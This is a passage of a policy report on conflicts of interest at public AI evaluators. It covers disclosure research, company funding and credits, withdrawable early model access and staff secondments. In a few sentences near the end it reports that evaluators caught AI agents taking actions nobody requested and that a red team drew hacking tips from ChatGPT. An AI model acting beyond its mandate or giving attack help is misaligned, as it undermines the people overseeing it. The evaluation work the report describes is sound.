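- Other advisers earned more when the estimator guessed too high, up to $5.50 for a guess more than $5 above the true value. Their estimators did not know this.
- The remaining advisers had the same reason to inflate their advice, but a note in large, bold type informed the estimator.

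Advisers also recorded their private estimates of each jar's value, with a bonus for accuracy, so the researchers could compare the advice with what each adviser believed.

| Average per jar | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high guesses, undisclosed | Adviser paid for high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Advice minus adviser's private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
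| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's earnings | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Advisers with a conflict inflated their advice, and those who knew that the estimator had been warned inflated it more than twice as much. Cain and colleagues offer two explanations. One is strategic exaggeration, in which advisers push their advice up because they expect the estimator to mark it down. The other is moral licensing, in which advisers feel less guilty about misleading someone who has had fair warning. In *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) later examined both as ways disclosure can make advice more biased.

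Estimators became more suspicious after disclosure, but not enough to offset the higher advice. The advice rose by $4, while the average gap between the advice and the guess widened by only about $2.50, a change that could be due to chance. Estimators made larger errors and earned less, and advisers earned more, although the differences in earnings fell just short of statistical significance.

One flaw in the experiment is that nearly everyone underestimated the jars' value, so inflated advice sometimes accidentally pushed estimators closer to the truth. The jars were worth $18.16 on average, and estimators who saw the disclosure guessed an average of $18.14. But their individual guesses were more scattered and further from the right answers than those of estimators who didn't see it.

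Cain's team addressed this in a follow-up with 261 people, who estimated the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh. Participants were better at judging houses than coins, each estimator kept the same adviser throughout, and the advisers had to write out the disclosure by hand. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $204,000, those with an undisclosed conflict $236,000, and those with a disclosed conflict $255,000. This time the estimators discounted the advice significantly, which tended to bring their estimates closer to the true price. Yet Cain reports that disclosure affected the two sides' earnings in much the same way as before.

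### Pressure to follow advice that one distrusts

Disclosure can also make bad advice harder to refuse. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013), in *The Burden of Disclosure*, paired 240 members of the public as advisers and choosers. Each chooser picked one of two dice games with small prizes. One game was plainly better, and 98% of people preferred it in a pilot test without advisers. Advisers with a conflict got to play only if the chooser picked the worse game.

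In an experiment by Sah and colleagues, 42% of choosers picked the worse game when advisers did not disclose their financial interest, compared with 76% when advisers had to disclose it on the form they handed over. Choosers who received a disclosure tended to trust the advice less, but they felt more uncomfortable rejecting it. Once both sides know what the adviser stands to lose, rejecting the advice feels like refusing a request for help.

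When the researchers made the better game worth about two and a half times as much, disclosure still raised the share choosing the worse one from 30% to 75%. The effect therefore doesn't seem to depend on prizes so small that choosers lost little by giving in.

The pressure was weaker when the information did not come from the adviser. In another version, 53% of choosers picked the worse game after reading about the conflict in the researchers' instructions, compared with 75% after hearing about it from the adviser. The pressure also eased when choosers could decide in private or change their minds later. A public database such as Open Payments should therefore put less pressure on patients than a physician who mentions a payment in person, provided that patients look at the database.

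### A trial with expert readers

Scientists who review papers for journals assess evidence for a living, so they may be better judges of biased advice than members of the public. *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2019) reports a randomised trial at the Annals of Emergency Medicine, a leading journal in its field. The trial covered 1,480 manuscripts and 838 reviewers between 2014 and 2018. Some reviewers of each manuscript received the authors' declarations of interests and others did not, so the researchers could compare scores for the same paper.

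Seeing the declarations made no detectable difference to reviewers' scores. On a five-point scale of overall quality, reviewers who saw them gave an average of 2.74, and those who did not gave 2.70. For manuscripts whose authors had declared a conflict, the averages were 2.96 with the declarations and 2.85 without, so reviewers who saw them were, if anything, slightly more generous. The trial was large enough to detect a change of 0.4 points, the smallest that the journal's editors had said would typically affect their decision. Reviewers still believed that they could correct for a conflict they knew about.

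Earlier studies had looked more promising. Clinicians who read short, fictional abstracts usually found them less credible if the authors had declared a conflict of interest. But the clinicians knew they were in a study, and most saw several abstracts in a row with different declarations, which made it easy to guess what the researchers were studying.

Loewenstein told Carnegie Mellon University that the trial was further evidence that disclosure had not dealt with conflicts of interest in medicine and academia. The results support that conclusion a little less strongly than he suggested. Only 115 of the manuscripts declared commercial funding, while many of the others declared grants from governments, charities or universities, which a reviewer might reasonably ignore. Disclosure barely changed the scores of the commercially funded papers either, but there were too few of them to rule out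 a modest effect. The researchers also had no independent measure of how biased each paper was, so they could not say how much lower the scores should have been.

The reviewers also had no instructions on how to respond to a disclosure. John and colleagues point out that there is no agreement on whether a reviewer who reads about a serious conflict of interest should recommend rejection, check the methods more closely or ask for another expert.

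### When advisers can refuse the payment

Physicians can avoid a conflict of interest by declining lunches paid for by companies, but the advisers in the coin-jar experiment could not avoid theirs. Neither could the decision makers in the Munich gift experiments, where disclosure also made little difference.

Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, tested whether this matters. Advisers saw a grid of 900 dots and knew how many were filled in. They advised someone who could see only nine of the dots. In the first experiment, all the advisers earned more if the other person guessed too high, and disclosure backfired as it had with the coins. The average advice was 29 dots too high without disclosure and 92 with it.

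The researchers then let advisers choose between earning $5 if the other person guessed accurately and $10 if that person guessed at least 100 dots too high. When their choice would remain secret, 63% took the $10 deal, but only 33% did when they had to disclose it. Among people who received advice, the share who guessed correctly rose from 14% to 35%. In a third experiment, mandatory disclosure reduced the share of advisers accepting a conflict of interest from 39% to 16%, and voluntary disclosure worked almost as well. Most of those who refused the conflict gave ethical reasons.

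Disclosure did not improve the advice of advisers who accepted the conflict anyway. In the third experiment, their advice was about 145 dots too high with or without mandatory disclosure. The people receiving advice did better with disclosure because fewer advisers had a conflict, which helped them even if they could not detect bias.

An extra $5 is easy to refuse, but speaking fees can exceed $1,000. Sah and Loewenstein argue that disclosure becomes a stronger deterrent as the temptation grows, because a company-funded holiday is more attractive than a free pen but also looks much worse in public. Field studies can test whether physicians respond this way.

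### What happened to prescribing

From 2009, Massachusetts required companies to disclose their payments to physicians, while several neighbouring states had no such law. Researchers could therefore run an early test of disclosure by comparing how prescribing changed on each side of the border, a method called difference-in-differences. If prescribing falls further in Massachusetts, the law is a likely cause, as long as the two sides would otherwise have followed the same trend.

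*Let the Sunshine In* (Guo, Sriram and Manchanda, 2020) used insurance claims for physicians in counties along the border. It found that prescriptions fell by 46–54% for branded statins, 50–56% for branded antidepressants and 31–32% for branded antipsychotics, according to Medical Xpress' *The impact of disclosure laws on prescription patterns* (2020).

Generic prescriptions fell too, though by less, which is puzzling because makers of generics rarely pay physicians. The researchers suggest that physicians began to watch all their prescribing more closely. In Medical Xpress' *Doctors write fewer prescriptions after sunshine laws reveal drug company payments* (2017), Puneet Manchanda worried that this could lead them to prescribe too little. That would be harmful for statins, which too few people already take. Alternatively, something besides the law may have reduced prescriptions in Massachusetts,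 in which case the estimates of the law's effect on branded drugs are also too high.

Matthew Chao and Ian Larkin studied the same law in *Regulating Conflicts of Interest in Medicine Through Public Disclosure*, using data on 5,730 physicians in five states and 262 drugs. They also found a significant fall in brand-name prescriptions, driven by physicians who had prescribed these drugs heavily before the law. But the fall may have been only about 4%, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Public Disclosure of Drug Company Gifts*, which seems to describe an earlier version of the research. The two studies cover different drugs and physicians, but that seems unlikely to explain a gap between 4% and 50%.

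The evidence on the federal Sunshine Act is closer to the smaller figure. *Impact of the Affordable Care Act's Physician Payments Sunshine Act* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2022) compared physicians in Massachusetts and Vermont, which already had disclosure laws, with physicians in nearby parts of New York, New Hampshire and Rhode Island, where the federal act should have changed more. Among 1,249 physicians, the act reduced new prescriptions of branded statins by 7%, with little change in generics. The reduction was 15% among the third of physicians whose prescriptions had cost the most beforehand.

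Chao and Larkin detected the fall in prescribing before Massachusetts had released any data, and Li and colleagues found the clearest decline after companies began reporting payments but before the government published them. Patients could not have been reacting to unpublished records, so it is more likely that physicians, companies or both changed their behaviour because they knew the payments would be made public.

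This is reasonable evidence of deterrence, but Li and colleagues studied only one class of drugs, and their data end in 2015, so the effect may have faded since. *Sunshine Act expansion and the prescription of generic medications* also notes that earlier studies of the act covered only certain drug classes and areas.

### Companies still pay

Drug and device companies reported $14.67 billion in payments and other benefits for 2025, according to the *Data Overview* from CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare and Open Payments. The total came twelve years after the first release of Open Payments data, and Healthcare Brew's *Pharma companies paid providers $14.7 billion in 2025. What does that mean?* calls it a record.

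| Type of payment | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| General payments (meals, travel, speaking, consulting) | $3.33 billion | $3.92 billion |
| Research payments | $8.52 billion | $9.5 billion |
| Ownership and investment interests | $1.34 billion | $1.25 billion |
| Total | about $13.2 billion | $14.67 billion |

The 2024 figures come from CMS as well. General payments, the category that includes the lunches, grew by about 18% in a year.

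Growth in payments alone does not prove that disclosure has failed. Payments might have risen faster without disclosure, and the figures are not adjusted for inflation. Nearly two-thirds of the 2025 total went to research, which the act was never meant to discourage. Still, companies clearly have no difficulty finding people who will accept publicly disclosed payments.

Disclosure may have changed the kind of payments more than the total. *Impact of US industry payment disclosure laws on payments to surgeons* links the Sunshine Act to a larger number of general payments, mostly for food and drink, but a lower median value. The paper interprets this as a sign that the law may be reducing undue influence. The lower median is not very reassuring, because even cheap meals have been linked to prescribing.

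The largest fees seem to have been hard to deter. In *The Effect of Information Disclosure on Industry Payments to Physicians*, Guo, Sriram and Manchanda (2017) found that heavier prescribers still received high consulting and speaking fees after disclosure. This counts against Sah and Loewenstein's idea that the embarrassment of disclosing a payment grows with the temptation to accept it.

### When disclosure helps

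Audiences rarely seem to correct for a payment's influence when the payment is disclosed. The laboratory studies mostly point that way, and so does the trial with journal reviewers, though one trial at one journal cannot settle how experts behave elsewhere. Disclosure can still reduce the influence of payments in other ways. Both the Massachusetts law and the Sunshine Act seem to have reduced brand-name prescribing, at least for a while, and people who would have to disclose a conflict may avoid it altogether, leaving no bias to correct.

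*Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) discusses experiments in which feedback, sanctions and professional norms made disclosure work better. Cain and Banker doubt that these results apply to medicine, because disclosure works best in experiments where the adviser is obviously lying, and a physician with an unconscious bias gives patients no such clue.

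Experiments so far offer little evidence that repeated dealings help, though they ought to, since people can learn which advisers mislead them. Estimators in the coin-jar study did no better after they began to learn the true values, and keeping the same adviser for four houses did not stop the advice from getting worse. But each experiment had only a few rounds, which is not much time to build or lose a reputation. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy ran a coin-jar experiment in which advisers had reputations to protect. They concluded that mandatory disclosure can still make matters worse, and that it may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

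Even experts need to know what to do with a disclosure, as the journal reviewers showed. John and colleagues suggest that editors could bring in an extra reviewer or a specialist in research methods when a paper has a serious conflict. Editors can use disclosures better than reviewers can, because they see many more papers and decide what happens to them. Outside pressure can also work. The American Medical Student Association grades US teaching hospitals on their conflict-of-interest policies, and Sah and Loewenstein credit the grades with encouraging many hospitals to tighten those policies.

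The best-supported condition for disclosure to correct a payment's influence is that people can refuse the tie they would have to disclose. Whether a public AI evaluator can refuse depends on the tie. AISI could do without a company's donation, but it needs access to the company's models.

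## What money, computing and model access do AI companies give public evaluators?

If companies stopped giving AISI early access, it could test their models only after release. Losing a donation of money or computing would do much less harm, so such donations raise different problems from access.

The table lists the money, computing and other help that companies have publicly promised to public evaluators, and to government-backed or university bodies that do related work. It leaves out staff, such as Meta-funded fellows, and early access to models for testing. "Not stated" means the detail is missing from the public announcements.

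| Giver | Recipient | What it gives | Value | Who decides how it is used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | AISI's Alignment Project | Funding | £5.6 million | AISI, with outside reviewers |
| Microsoft | AISI's Alignment Project | Funding | Not stated | AISI, with outside reviewers |
| Amazon Web Services | AISI's Alignment Project | Cloud-computing credits | Up to £5 million | AISI, with outside reviewers |
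| Anthropic | AISI's Alignment Project | Not stated | Not stated | AISI, with outside reviewers |
| OpenAI | UK AI Biosecurity Lab | Computing and model credits, model access | £100 million | Not stated |
| Anthropic | UK AI Biosecurity Lab | Model credits, model access, technical support | Up to £100 million | Not stated |
| Google DeepMind | UK AI Biosecurity Lab | Joint research, possibly model access | Not stated | Not stated |
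| Nvidia | British university research groups | Computing | $250 million over five years | Not stated |
| Scale | CAISSI | Joint work on a chemistry test | Not stated | CAISSI chose the subject |

The announcements also leave out the contracts and any conditions the donors attached. Outsiders cannot tell, for example, whether a company may stop paying early or whether it sees research results before publication.

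### The Alignment Project

The Alignment Project is AISI's fund for research on alignment, which means making AI systems reliably do what people intend. It began on 30 July 2025 with over £15 million, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Most of the original backers were public bodies and philanthropic organisations, but two were companies, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. Amazon Web Services offered researchers up to £5 million in credits to use its cloud computers. The government did not publish how much Anthropic contributed or whether its contribution was money.

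In February 2026 another £12 million brought the total to about £27 million. OpenAI pledged £5.6 million, nearly half of the new funding. Microsoft joined at the same time, along with three smaller backers and an Australian government institute, but the government did not say how much Microsoft pledged. If the £12 million covers all the new pledges, Microsoft's share is at most about £6.4 million.

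The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes how the institute chose the first recipients. It received more than 800 applications from 42 countries and assessed them for relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical use and the strength of the team. It then helped 101 shortlisted applicants improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a "moderation board" assessed the full proposals, and 60 projects won funding. One, led by economists at Yale and MIT, studies how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control. Another, at Stanford, aims to make the outcome of training a model easier to predict.

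Each project can receive up to £1 million, or more in some cases. If the first 60 projects received all £27 million, the average would be £450,000. However, AISI planned to open a second round in summer 2026 and did not say in its February announcement how much of the money was for that round.

This process gives donors no vote, but companies could have some indirect influence through the advisory board, which guides the fund's research priorities. One of the board's seven members, Sydney Levine, is a research scientist at Google DeepMind, according to the UK government. Google DeepMind is not a listed backer, but it has a research agreement with AISI.

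The AI Security Institute describes that agreement on its website as a deepening of an existing partnership.

The most obvious conflict of interest in the first round involves a grant to a non-profit, LawZero, rather than a company. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded LawZero and also sits on the advisory board. There is no indication in AISI's account that advisers chose the winners, and LawZero may well have deserved its grant. But Bengio's two roles are still a conflict under Thompson's definition, and there is nothing in the announcement about whether he stepped aside from any discussion of the project.

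### Does the fund make AISI dependent on companies?

According to published records, the Alignment Project's money goes to outside researchers, not to AISI's testing. A government budget of £66 million a year pays for AISI's testers and their equipment. If OpenAI cancelled its pledge, some alignment researchers would lose their grants, but AISI could still afford to test OpenAI's next model.

OpenAI's £5.6 million is about 21% of the £27 million fund. If paid in a single year, it would equal about 8.5% of AISI's annual budget, and less if spread over several years. It is under 2% of the £360 million that, according to The Star, the British government has committed to the institute in total. The total company share of the fund is larger than OpenAI's. If the £27 million includes Amazon's credits, which is unclear, OpenAI and Amazon together account for up to 39%, not counting anything from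 Microsoft or Anthropic.

AISI would still lose out without OpenAI's pledge, because its Alignment Project could support about 12 fewer projects of average size. The government calls the fund the institute's flagship, and AISI's own scientists mentor the researchers it funds. The launch announcement also invited more companies to contribute, so AISI has a reason to stay on good terms with the firms it tests.

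This tie is weaker than a lunch or a speaking fee in one respect, because no tester gains personally. The Munich experiments tested gifts to the person making the decision, so they cannot show whether people return a favour as readily when the gift goes to a cause they care about.

The companies also have ordinary business reasons to contribute. Mia Glaese, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, said that the company's support complements its internal work on alignment. A company that can't make its products work as intended will struggle to sell them, so OpenAI may get £5.6 million worth of useful research without any favours from AISI. But a donor that expects to use the research has a reason to care which projects win. The published selection process gives some protection against donor influence, although AISI would do better to publish the donors' terms as well.

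### Computing and model credits in Britain

The AI Biosecurity Lab will depend on companies far more than AISI does. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) describes a new non-profit that will use AI to detect biological threats and speed up work on vaccines and treatments. The government is to provide £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic are to provide up to £200 million between them, so companies could supply two-thirds of the lab's resources.

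*UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) notes that none of the companies' share is cash. Unlike cash, credits can be spent only on the giver's products, and a company that values them at its normal prices may pay much less than that to provide them. A laboratory that builds its tools around one company's models may also find it expensive to switch suppliers when the credits run out.

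OpenAI will provide access to its biology model through a programme called Rosalind Biodefense. In *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, it offers to sponsor "trusted developers" who use the model to build defences against disease. Limiting access is a sensible precaution because the model could also help an attacker, but it makes access depend on whether OpenAI trusts the developer.

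The lab is not a public evaluator, and most of its planned work does not involve judging its sponsors. However, its remit includes biological risks created by AI, and it will help the medicines regulator prepare to regulate drugs designed by AI. It could therefore find evidence that a sponsor's model is dangerous while relying on that model for its daily work. Having at least two competing suppliers should help, and the planned scientific advisory committee should too if its members are independent of the companies, but the government has not yet published the details.

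Nvidia, which makes the chips that many AI developers use, has made a larger pledge of $50 million of computing a year for five years, according to The News International's *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety* (2026). The named recipients, which do not include AISI, are research groups led by Oxford and University College London, together with Imperial College London.

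At the exchange rate The Star used, $50 million is about £37 million, more than half of AISI's annual budget. Nvidia has less interest than OpenAI in how a particular model performs on a test, because it can sell chips to all the developers, but it does benefit when the whole industry grows. Academics are among the few people who could check AISI's work, and this pledge would make more of them dependent on an AI company too.

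### Scale's partnership with the US centre

The US centre, CAISI, has a much smaller budget than AISI, so outside help could affect its work more. One way a company can help is through a cooperative research and development agreement, under which it does research with a government laboratory. The laboratory can contribute staff, equipment and facilities but cannot pay the company, which can contribute money as well as work.

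CAISSI has had such an agreement since February 2025 with Scale, a company that builds tests for AI systems. Their first joint product, DualChem, came out in October 2026, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). It consists of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose. Such a question might be about how to make a protein, with no mention of what the protein is for. Experts selected the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them.

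Scale then ran the test on about 30 leading models. They generally got about half the questions right, and the best scored roughly 67%. Models usually answered even when they identified a possible harmful use for a question. Scale's researchers had expected more refusals when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that the government chose chemistry as the subject and must make the final analysis and policy decisions itself. That leaves an important choice with CAISI, but whoever writes the questions still has a lot of influence over the result, because models can look safer or more dangerous depending on how hard the questions are and what counts as a harmful answer.

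The results are unflattering to AI developers, so there is no sign that Scale favored them. Scale has a more direct interest in selling tests. Fenkell said it could easily build similar ones in any field the government cares about, and alarming results make further tests look more necessary. Scale also works for private companies, some of which might gain from seeing the questions in advance. Fenkell stressed that the data must stay hidden from models for the results to be trustworthy, and CAISSI has to rely on Scale to keep it hidden.

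### Private gifts through a NIST foundation

Some members of Congress want to open a broader route for private money by creating a non-profit foundation that would accept gifts and support NIST, CAISI's parent agency. NIST has funding problems. *NIST Needs an Independent Foundation to Support its Role* (Langevin, 2024) describes mould and leaking roofs in the agency's buildings, and notes that Congress approved $1.157 billion for NIST when the president had asked for about $1.5 billion.

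Representative Haley Stevens introduced the bill in June 2024, and senators introduced a companion bill in July. The House Science Committee passed the House bill, according to the Institute for Progress, a think tank that supports the idea, but it did not become law before that Congress ended. Four senators introduced a new version, the *Expanding Partnerships for Innovation and Competitiveness Act*, in 2025. It will also lapse if the present Congress does not pass it by early January 2027.

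Under the Senate bill, the foundation could accept money from companies, pay for research and fellowships, and transfer funds and property to NIST. It would have several safeguards:

- Its annual report would have to name every donor and any restrictions on how NIST or the foundation may use the gift.
- Its rules would have to set "appropriate limits" on donors' power to choose the use or recipient of their money.
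- Board members and staff could not take part in decisions that affected their own finances, those of a relative, or those of a business with which they were negotiating a job.
- Its activities could not compromise, or appear to compromise, the integrity of a government agency.

The last of these covers independence in appearance as well as in fact, which is more than many conflict-of-interest rules do. But the bill lets the board decide which limits on donors are appropriate, and it does not expressly stop a company from donating while CAISSI is testing that company's model. The recusal rule covers the people who run the foundation, but a donor can have a stake in a test even when none of those people do.

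The bill would also make the foundation depend on donors. NIST could give it at most $1.25 million a year, and the foundation would need a plan to support itself within five years. Supporters see the reliance on donors as a strength. The Institute for Progress calculates that similar foundations have raised an average of $67 for every $1 from the government. The institute also names conflicts of interest with donors as one of the two main challenges for the bill.

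The Federation of American Scientists' *A NIST Foundation to Support the Agency’s AI Mandate* proposes stricter rules. Donors would have no say in managing projects, and the foundation would tell them that a gift does not buy a particular research focus. They would have to disclose any interest in the projects they wanted to fund, and could not remain anonymous in financial reports.

In two earlier cases that illustrate the concern, donors funded research while having a large financial interest in what it found. The National Football League paid for research on brain disease through the foundation that supports the National Institutes of Health, and allegedly tried to influence the choice of researchers. Coca-Cola gave the foundation that supports the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention money for research on obesity and diet.

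A NIST foundation could create the same problem for AI testing. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the Institute for Progress has suggested that the foundation pay for rapid evaluations of new AI systems. Company money would then support testing directly, unlike the Alignment Project's money. A gift the size of OpenAI's pledge, roughly $7.5 million, would equal about three-quarters of CAISI's yearly budget, so losing it would hurt CAISI much more than losing OpenAI's pledge would hurt AISI.

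### What early access provides

Public evaluators need more from developers than an ordinary account. Early access lets them find a dangerous ability or a weak safeguard before the public can use the model. They may also need a version with its safeguards switched off, because they can learn little about how well a model can hack if it refuses to help with hacking. AISI tested OpenAI models with their safeguards switched off on its simulated company network.

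Developers have provided this kind of help voluntarily. In October 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI described working with AISI and the US centre to test and strengthen their safeguards (Whittaker, *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*). A few weeks earlier, the British government had reported that developers were giving testers "deep system access". Google, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to let the US government review their models before release (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

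In return, companies get free testing from specialists and a chance to fix problems before criminals find them. They can also tell customers and politicians that a government has examined the model. These benefits give an evaluator some bargaining power even without legal powers, though not enough to force a company to hand over a model.

### Who can withdraw access?

AISI can easily lose access to models, as events in September 2026 showed. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic declined early that month to submit its latest model to the institute, which led to fears in Britain that only Washington would review the most advanced systems. Then the White House's request to hold back new models became public. Kelly (2026) notes in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that it came two days after Anthropic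 and OpenAI had released several new models.

The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director made the request. An official said the US wanted to secure its own systems before sharing the models with partners (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). By then, Anthropic had withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from AISI and made it available only to certain American organisations.

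The US government reversed its position in October. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes this as a sign of a softer stance on international safety work. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, had reportedly lobbied for the change. He said he was "very confident" that AISI would be able to test the latest models, but that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

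None of these accounts suggests that AISI lost access because it published something a company disliked, so the episode is poor evidence that companies punish critical evaluators. It does show that AISI needs both the developers and the US government to cooperate, and that it has no legal remedy if either stops.

### Who sees the results first?

Developers often see AISI's findings before the public does, so that they can fix weak safeguards first. Publishing a working attack before the fix would help criminals.

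The same arrangement gives the developer time to dispute a finding or ask for softer wording. The developer may be right, for example if the testers misunderstood how a safeguard worked. But readers of the final report can't tell which changes corrected a mistake and which only spared the developer embarrassment.

Public accounts of these arrangements do not establish who can hold back publication. A developer might have a veto, a right to remove confidential details, or only a chance to comment, and each would affect independence differently. Governments can also keep findings private for their own reasons.

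AISI published its findings on Anthropic's Mythos model six days after the company announced the model, according to The Star. A long delay in publication is therefore unlikely in this case, but the timing does not show what, if anything, AISI left out or whether Anthropic asked for changes.

### Is access a kind of payment?

Model access that a company can withdraw has some of the features that make payments a problem, since it is valuable and only the developer can provide it before release. AISI was the only government organisation outside the US to receive Mythos for safety testing, and security experts widely cited its findings. Its staff know that the institute would lose much of its influence if it did not receive the next model. This could affect how long they keep trying to break a safeguard or how strongly they word a conclusion, even if the company makes no threat.

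In some ways access creates more pressure than a gift. In the Munich experiments, recipients could not expect further gifts from the same person, but AISI deals with the same few companies repeatedly. A physician who turns down a lunch can still treat patients, whereas an evaluator that turns down early access gives up a large part of its job.

The main objection is that access serves the evaluator's primary interest, which is to reach an accurate judgement. Testers need the model for that, and they don't become richer when a company gives it to them. A hygiene inspector likewise needs to enter a restaurant's kitchen, and people don't generally consider it a bribe when the restaurant lets the inspector in.

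This objection is right about access itself, but companies can also withdraw access. Unlike a hygiene inspector, who usually has a legal right to enter a restaurant, AISI has no legal right to the models, so a company can offer access as a favour. The institute's wish to keep receiving models is a secondary interest that could conflict with its duty to publish an accurate report, even though no individual tester profits.

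AISI's published findings give some reason to doubt that company support has changed its judgement. Stan reports that its testers have caught AI agents taking actions that no one had asked them to take. Its red team also got hacking tips from ChatGPT. These results are stronger evidence of its independence than the finding that OpenAI's latest models could break into a well-defended network, because they reveal faults without also advertising the models' abilities. OpenAI did not withdraw AISI's access after the ChatGPT result, and still let it test later models with their safeguards off.

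Published findings are only part of the evidence, though, because any leniency toward companies would show up in the tests AISI never ran and the sentences it removed from drafts. A lenient AISI could still publish a few critical reports, just as a physician who favours the company that buys lunch may sometimes prescribe a rival's drug.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, offer a possible comparison because their developers cannot withdraw AISI's access after releasing them. AISI already tests such models and recently found that two of them, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the hacking abilities of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Researchers could check whether AISI spends as much effort on breaking closed models' safeguards as on breaking those of open models, and whether it reports similar faults equally bluntly. They would need AISI's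 testing records to do this properly, because the published reports do not show how hard the testers tried.

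## What happens when staff move between AI companies and government?

AISI and CAISI need skilled people as well as access to models, and many of the people who know advanced AI best work for the companies that build it. An employee's tie to one of these companies differs from a company's donation to a research fund, because the employee may run the test or write the report.

Such ties take four main forms, with different incentives:

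- A secondee will probably go back to the company that sent them, so it can affect their next promotion as well as, in many cases, this month's salary.
- A company-funded fellow works for someone else, such as a university, with the company's money. The company cannot dismiss the fellow, but it can decline to pay for another year.
- A former employee no longer depends on the company for a salary. They may still have friends there, share its outlook or own its shares.
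- An official who hopes to join a company has nothing to declare yet, but has a reason not to annoy a possible employer.

### Secondees in the UK science ministry

openDemocracy's *Top civil servant boomeranged between government and Tony Blair Institute* reports that three outside organisations have placed staff in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which housed AISI in its early years. One was Faculty, a British company that sells AI software and advice, which sent a mid-level employee for four months from October 2024. Another was the Tony Blair Institute (TBI), the former prime minister's think tank and consultancy, which paid for its policy adviser Tom Westgarth to spend 11 months in the department from November 2024. Westgarth wrote on LinkedIn that he had played a key role in drafting the AI Opportunities Action Plan, the government's main plan for AI.

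In the remaining case, Laura Gilbert, a senior civil servant who had led a technical AI team, left government and then came back on secondment to help move the team into DSIT. After four months she became head of AI at the TBI. The article says the TBI seconded her, but Gilbert told openDemocracy that it was the Ellison Institute of Technology, a research organisation set up by Larry Ellison, co-founder of the software company Oracle. Either way, rules meant to stop former officials from lobbying their old colleagues are of little use when a former official is working inside government again.

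A secondment can also be a valuable gift to a politician. During the 2024 election campaign, Faculty lent a staff member to Peter Kyle, who later ran DSIT, for one day a week over two months. Labour valued this at £36,000, which openDemocracy estimates is about £600 an hour. Faculty has since won its two largest public contracts, worth £6 million and £4.5 million, from other departments. The openDemocracy article does not connect these contracts to the secondments.

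A government spokesperson told openDemocracy that they "make no apologies for bringing cutting-edge expertise" into government, and that the usual ethics rules apply to all secondees. But the government would not describe what Faculty's employee had worked on, so outsiders cannot tell which decisions the employee should have stayed out of.

None of these secondees came from a company whose models AISI is known to test, and openDemocracy does not report that any of them worked at AISI. No secondee from an AI developer to CAISSI has been named either. This is weak evidence that there has never been one, because the DSIT secondments came to light mostly through a journalist's work.

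### Company staff on leave in the US government

The US government has set up a formal route for company staff to join it through the Tech Force, a programme to recruit about 1,000 technologists a year for one or two years, mainly to modernise federal computer systems and speed up the use of AI. It had about 500 engineers by November 2026, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). Most recruits are early in their careers, but OPM, the federal personnel agency that runs the programme, also wants more than 100 managers from partner companies, which include OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Nvidia. According to OPM, the partners also include Scale, which built a chemistry test with CAISSI.

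The managers can take unpaid leave and remain employees of their companies. They don't have to sell their shares (Nextgov/FCW, *Trump’s Tech Force hiring effort extends application deadline*, 2026). Many will also have restricted stock units, which are shares that a company promises to employees and hands over in instalments if they stay. These raised a legal problem because a federal law bars officials from taking outside pay for their government work.

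*Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209* (2026), from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, considers a hypothetical employee who received stock units in December 2024, before any talk of government service. The shares were due in quarterly installments over three years. The only condition was continued employment, and the company treated people on other kinds of leave the same way. The opinion concludes that the shares were generally payment for past work at the company, so the employee could keep receiving them while in government.

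The conclusion depends on some favourable assumptions. OPM asked the advisers to assume that Tech Force members would recuse themselves from any matter affecting their own company, and described the jobs as separate technology projects with no policymaking. The advisers considered large, publicly traded companies but not start-ups. Scott Kupor, OPM's director, has said that the programme will keep former company staff out of purchasing decisions, according to Fortune (2026).

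Richard Painter, a White House ethics lawyer under President George W. Bush, doubts that recusal will be so simple. He told Nextgov/FCW that someone who advises the government on AI while owning AI shares "would have been a no-go" in the Bush administration (*DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists*, 2026).

The objection would be especially strong at CAISSI. Testing AI models is not on the Tech Force's list of project types, but LawAI's *US Tech Force* argues that such work would suit the programme well. If CAISSI took on a manager on leave from OpenAI, it could easily keep the manager away from tests of OpenAI's models. But a damaging report on Google's latest model could also raise the value of OpenAI's shares, and a new testing method could affect every developer. A recusal broad enough to cover all this would leave the manager with very little of CAISSI's main work to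 do.

### Fellows whose posts a company pays for

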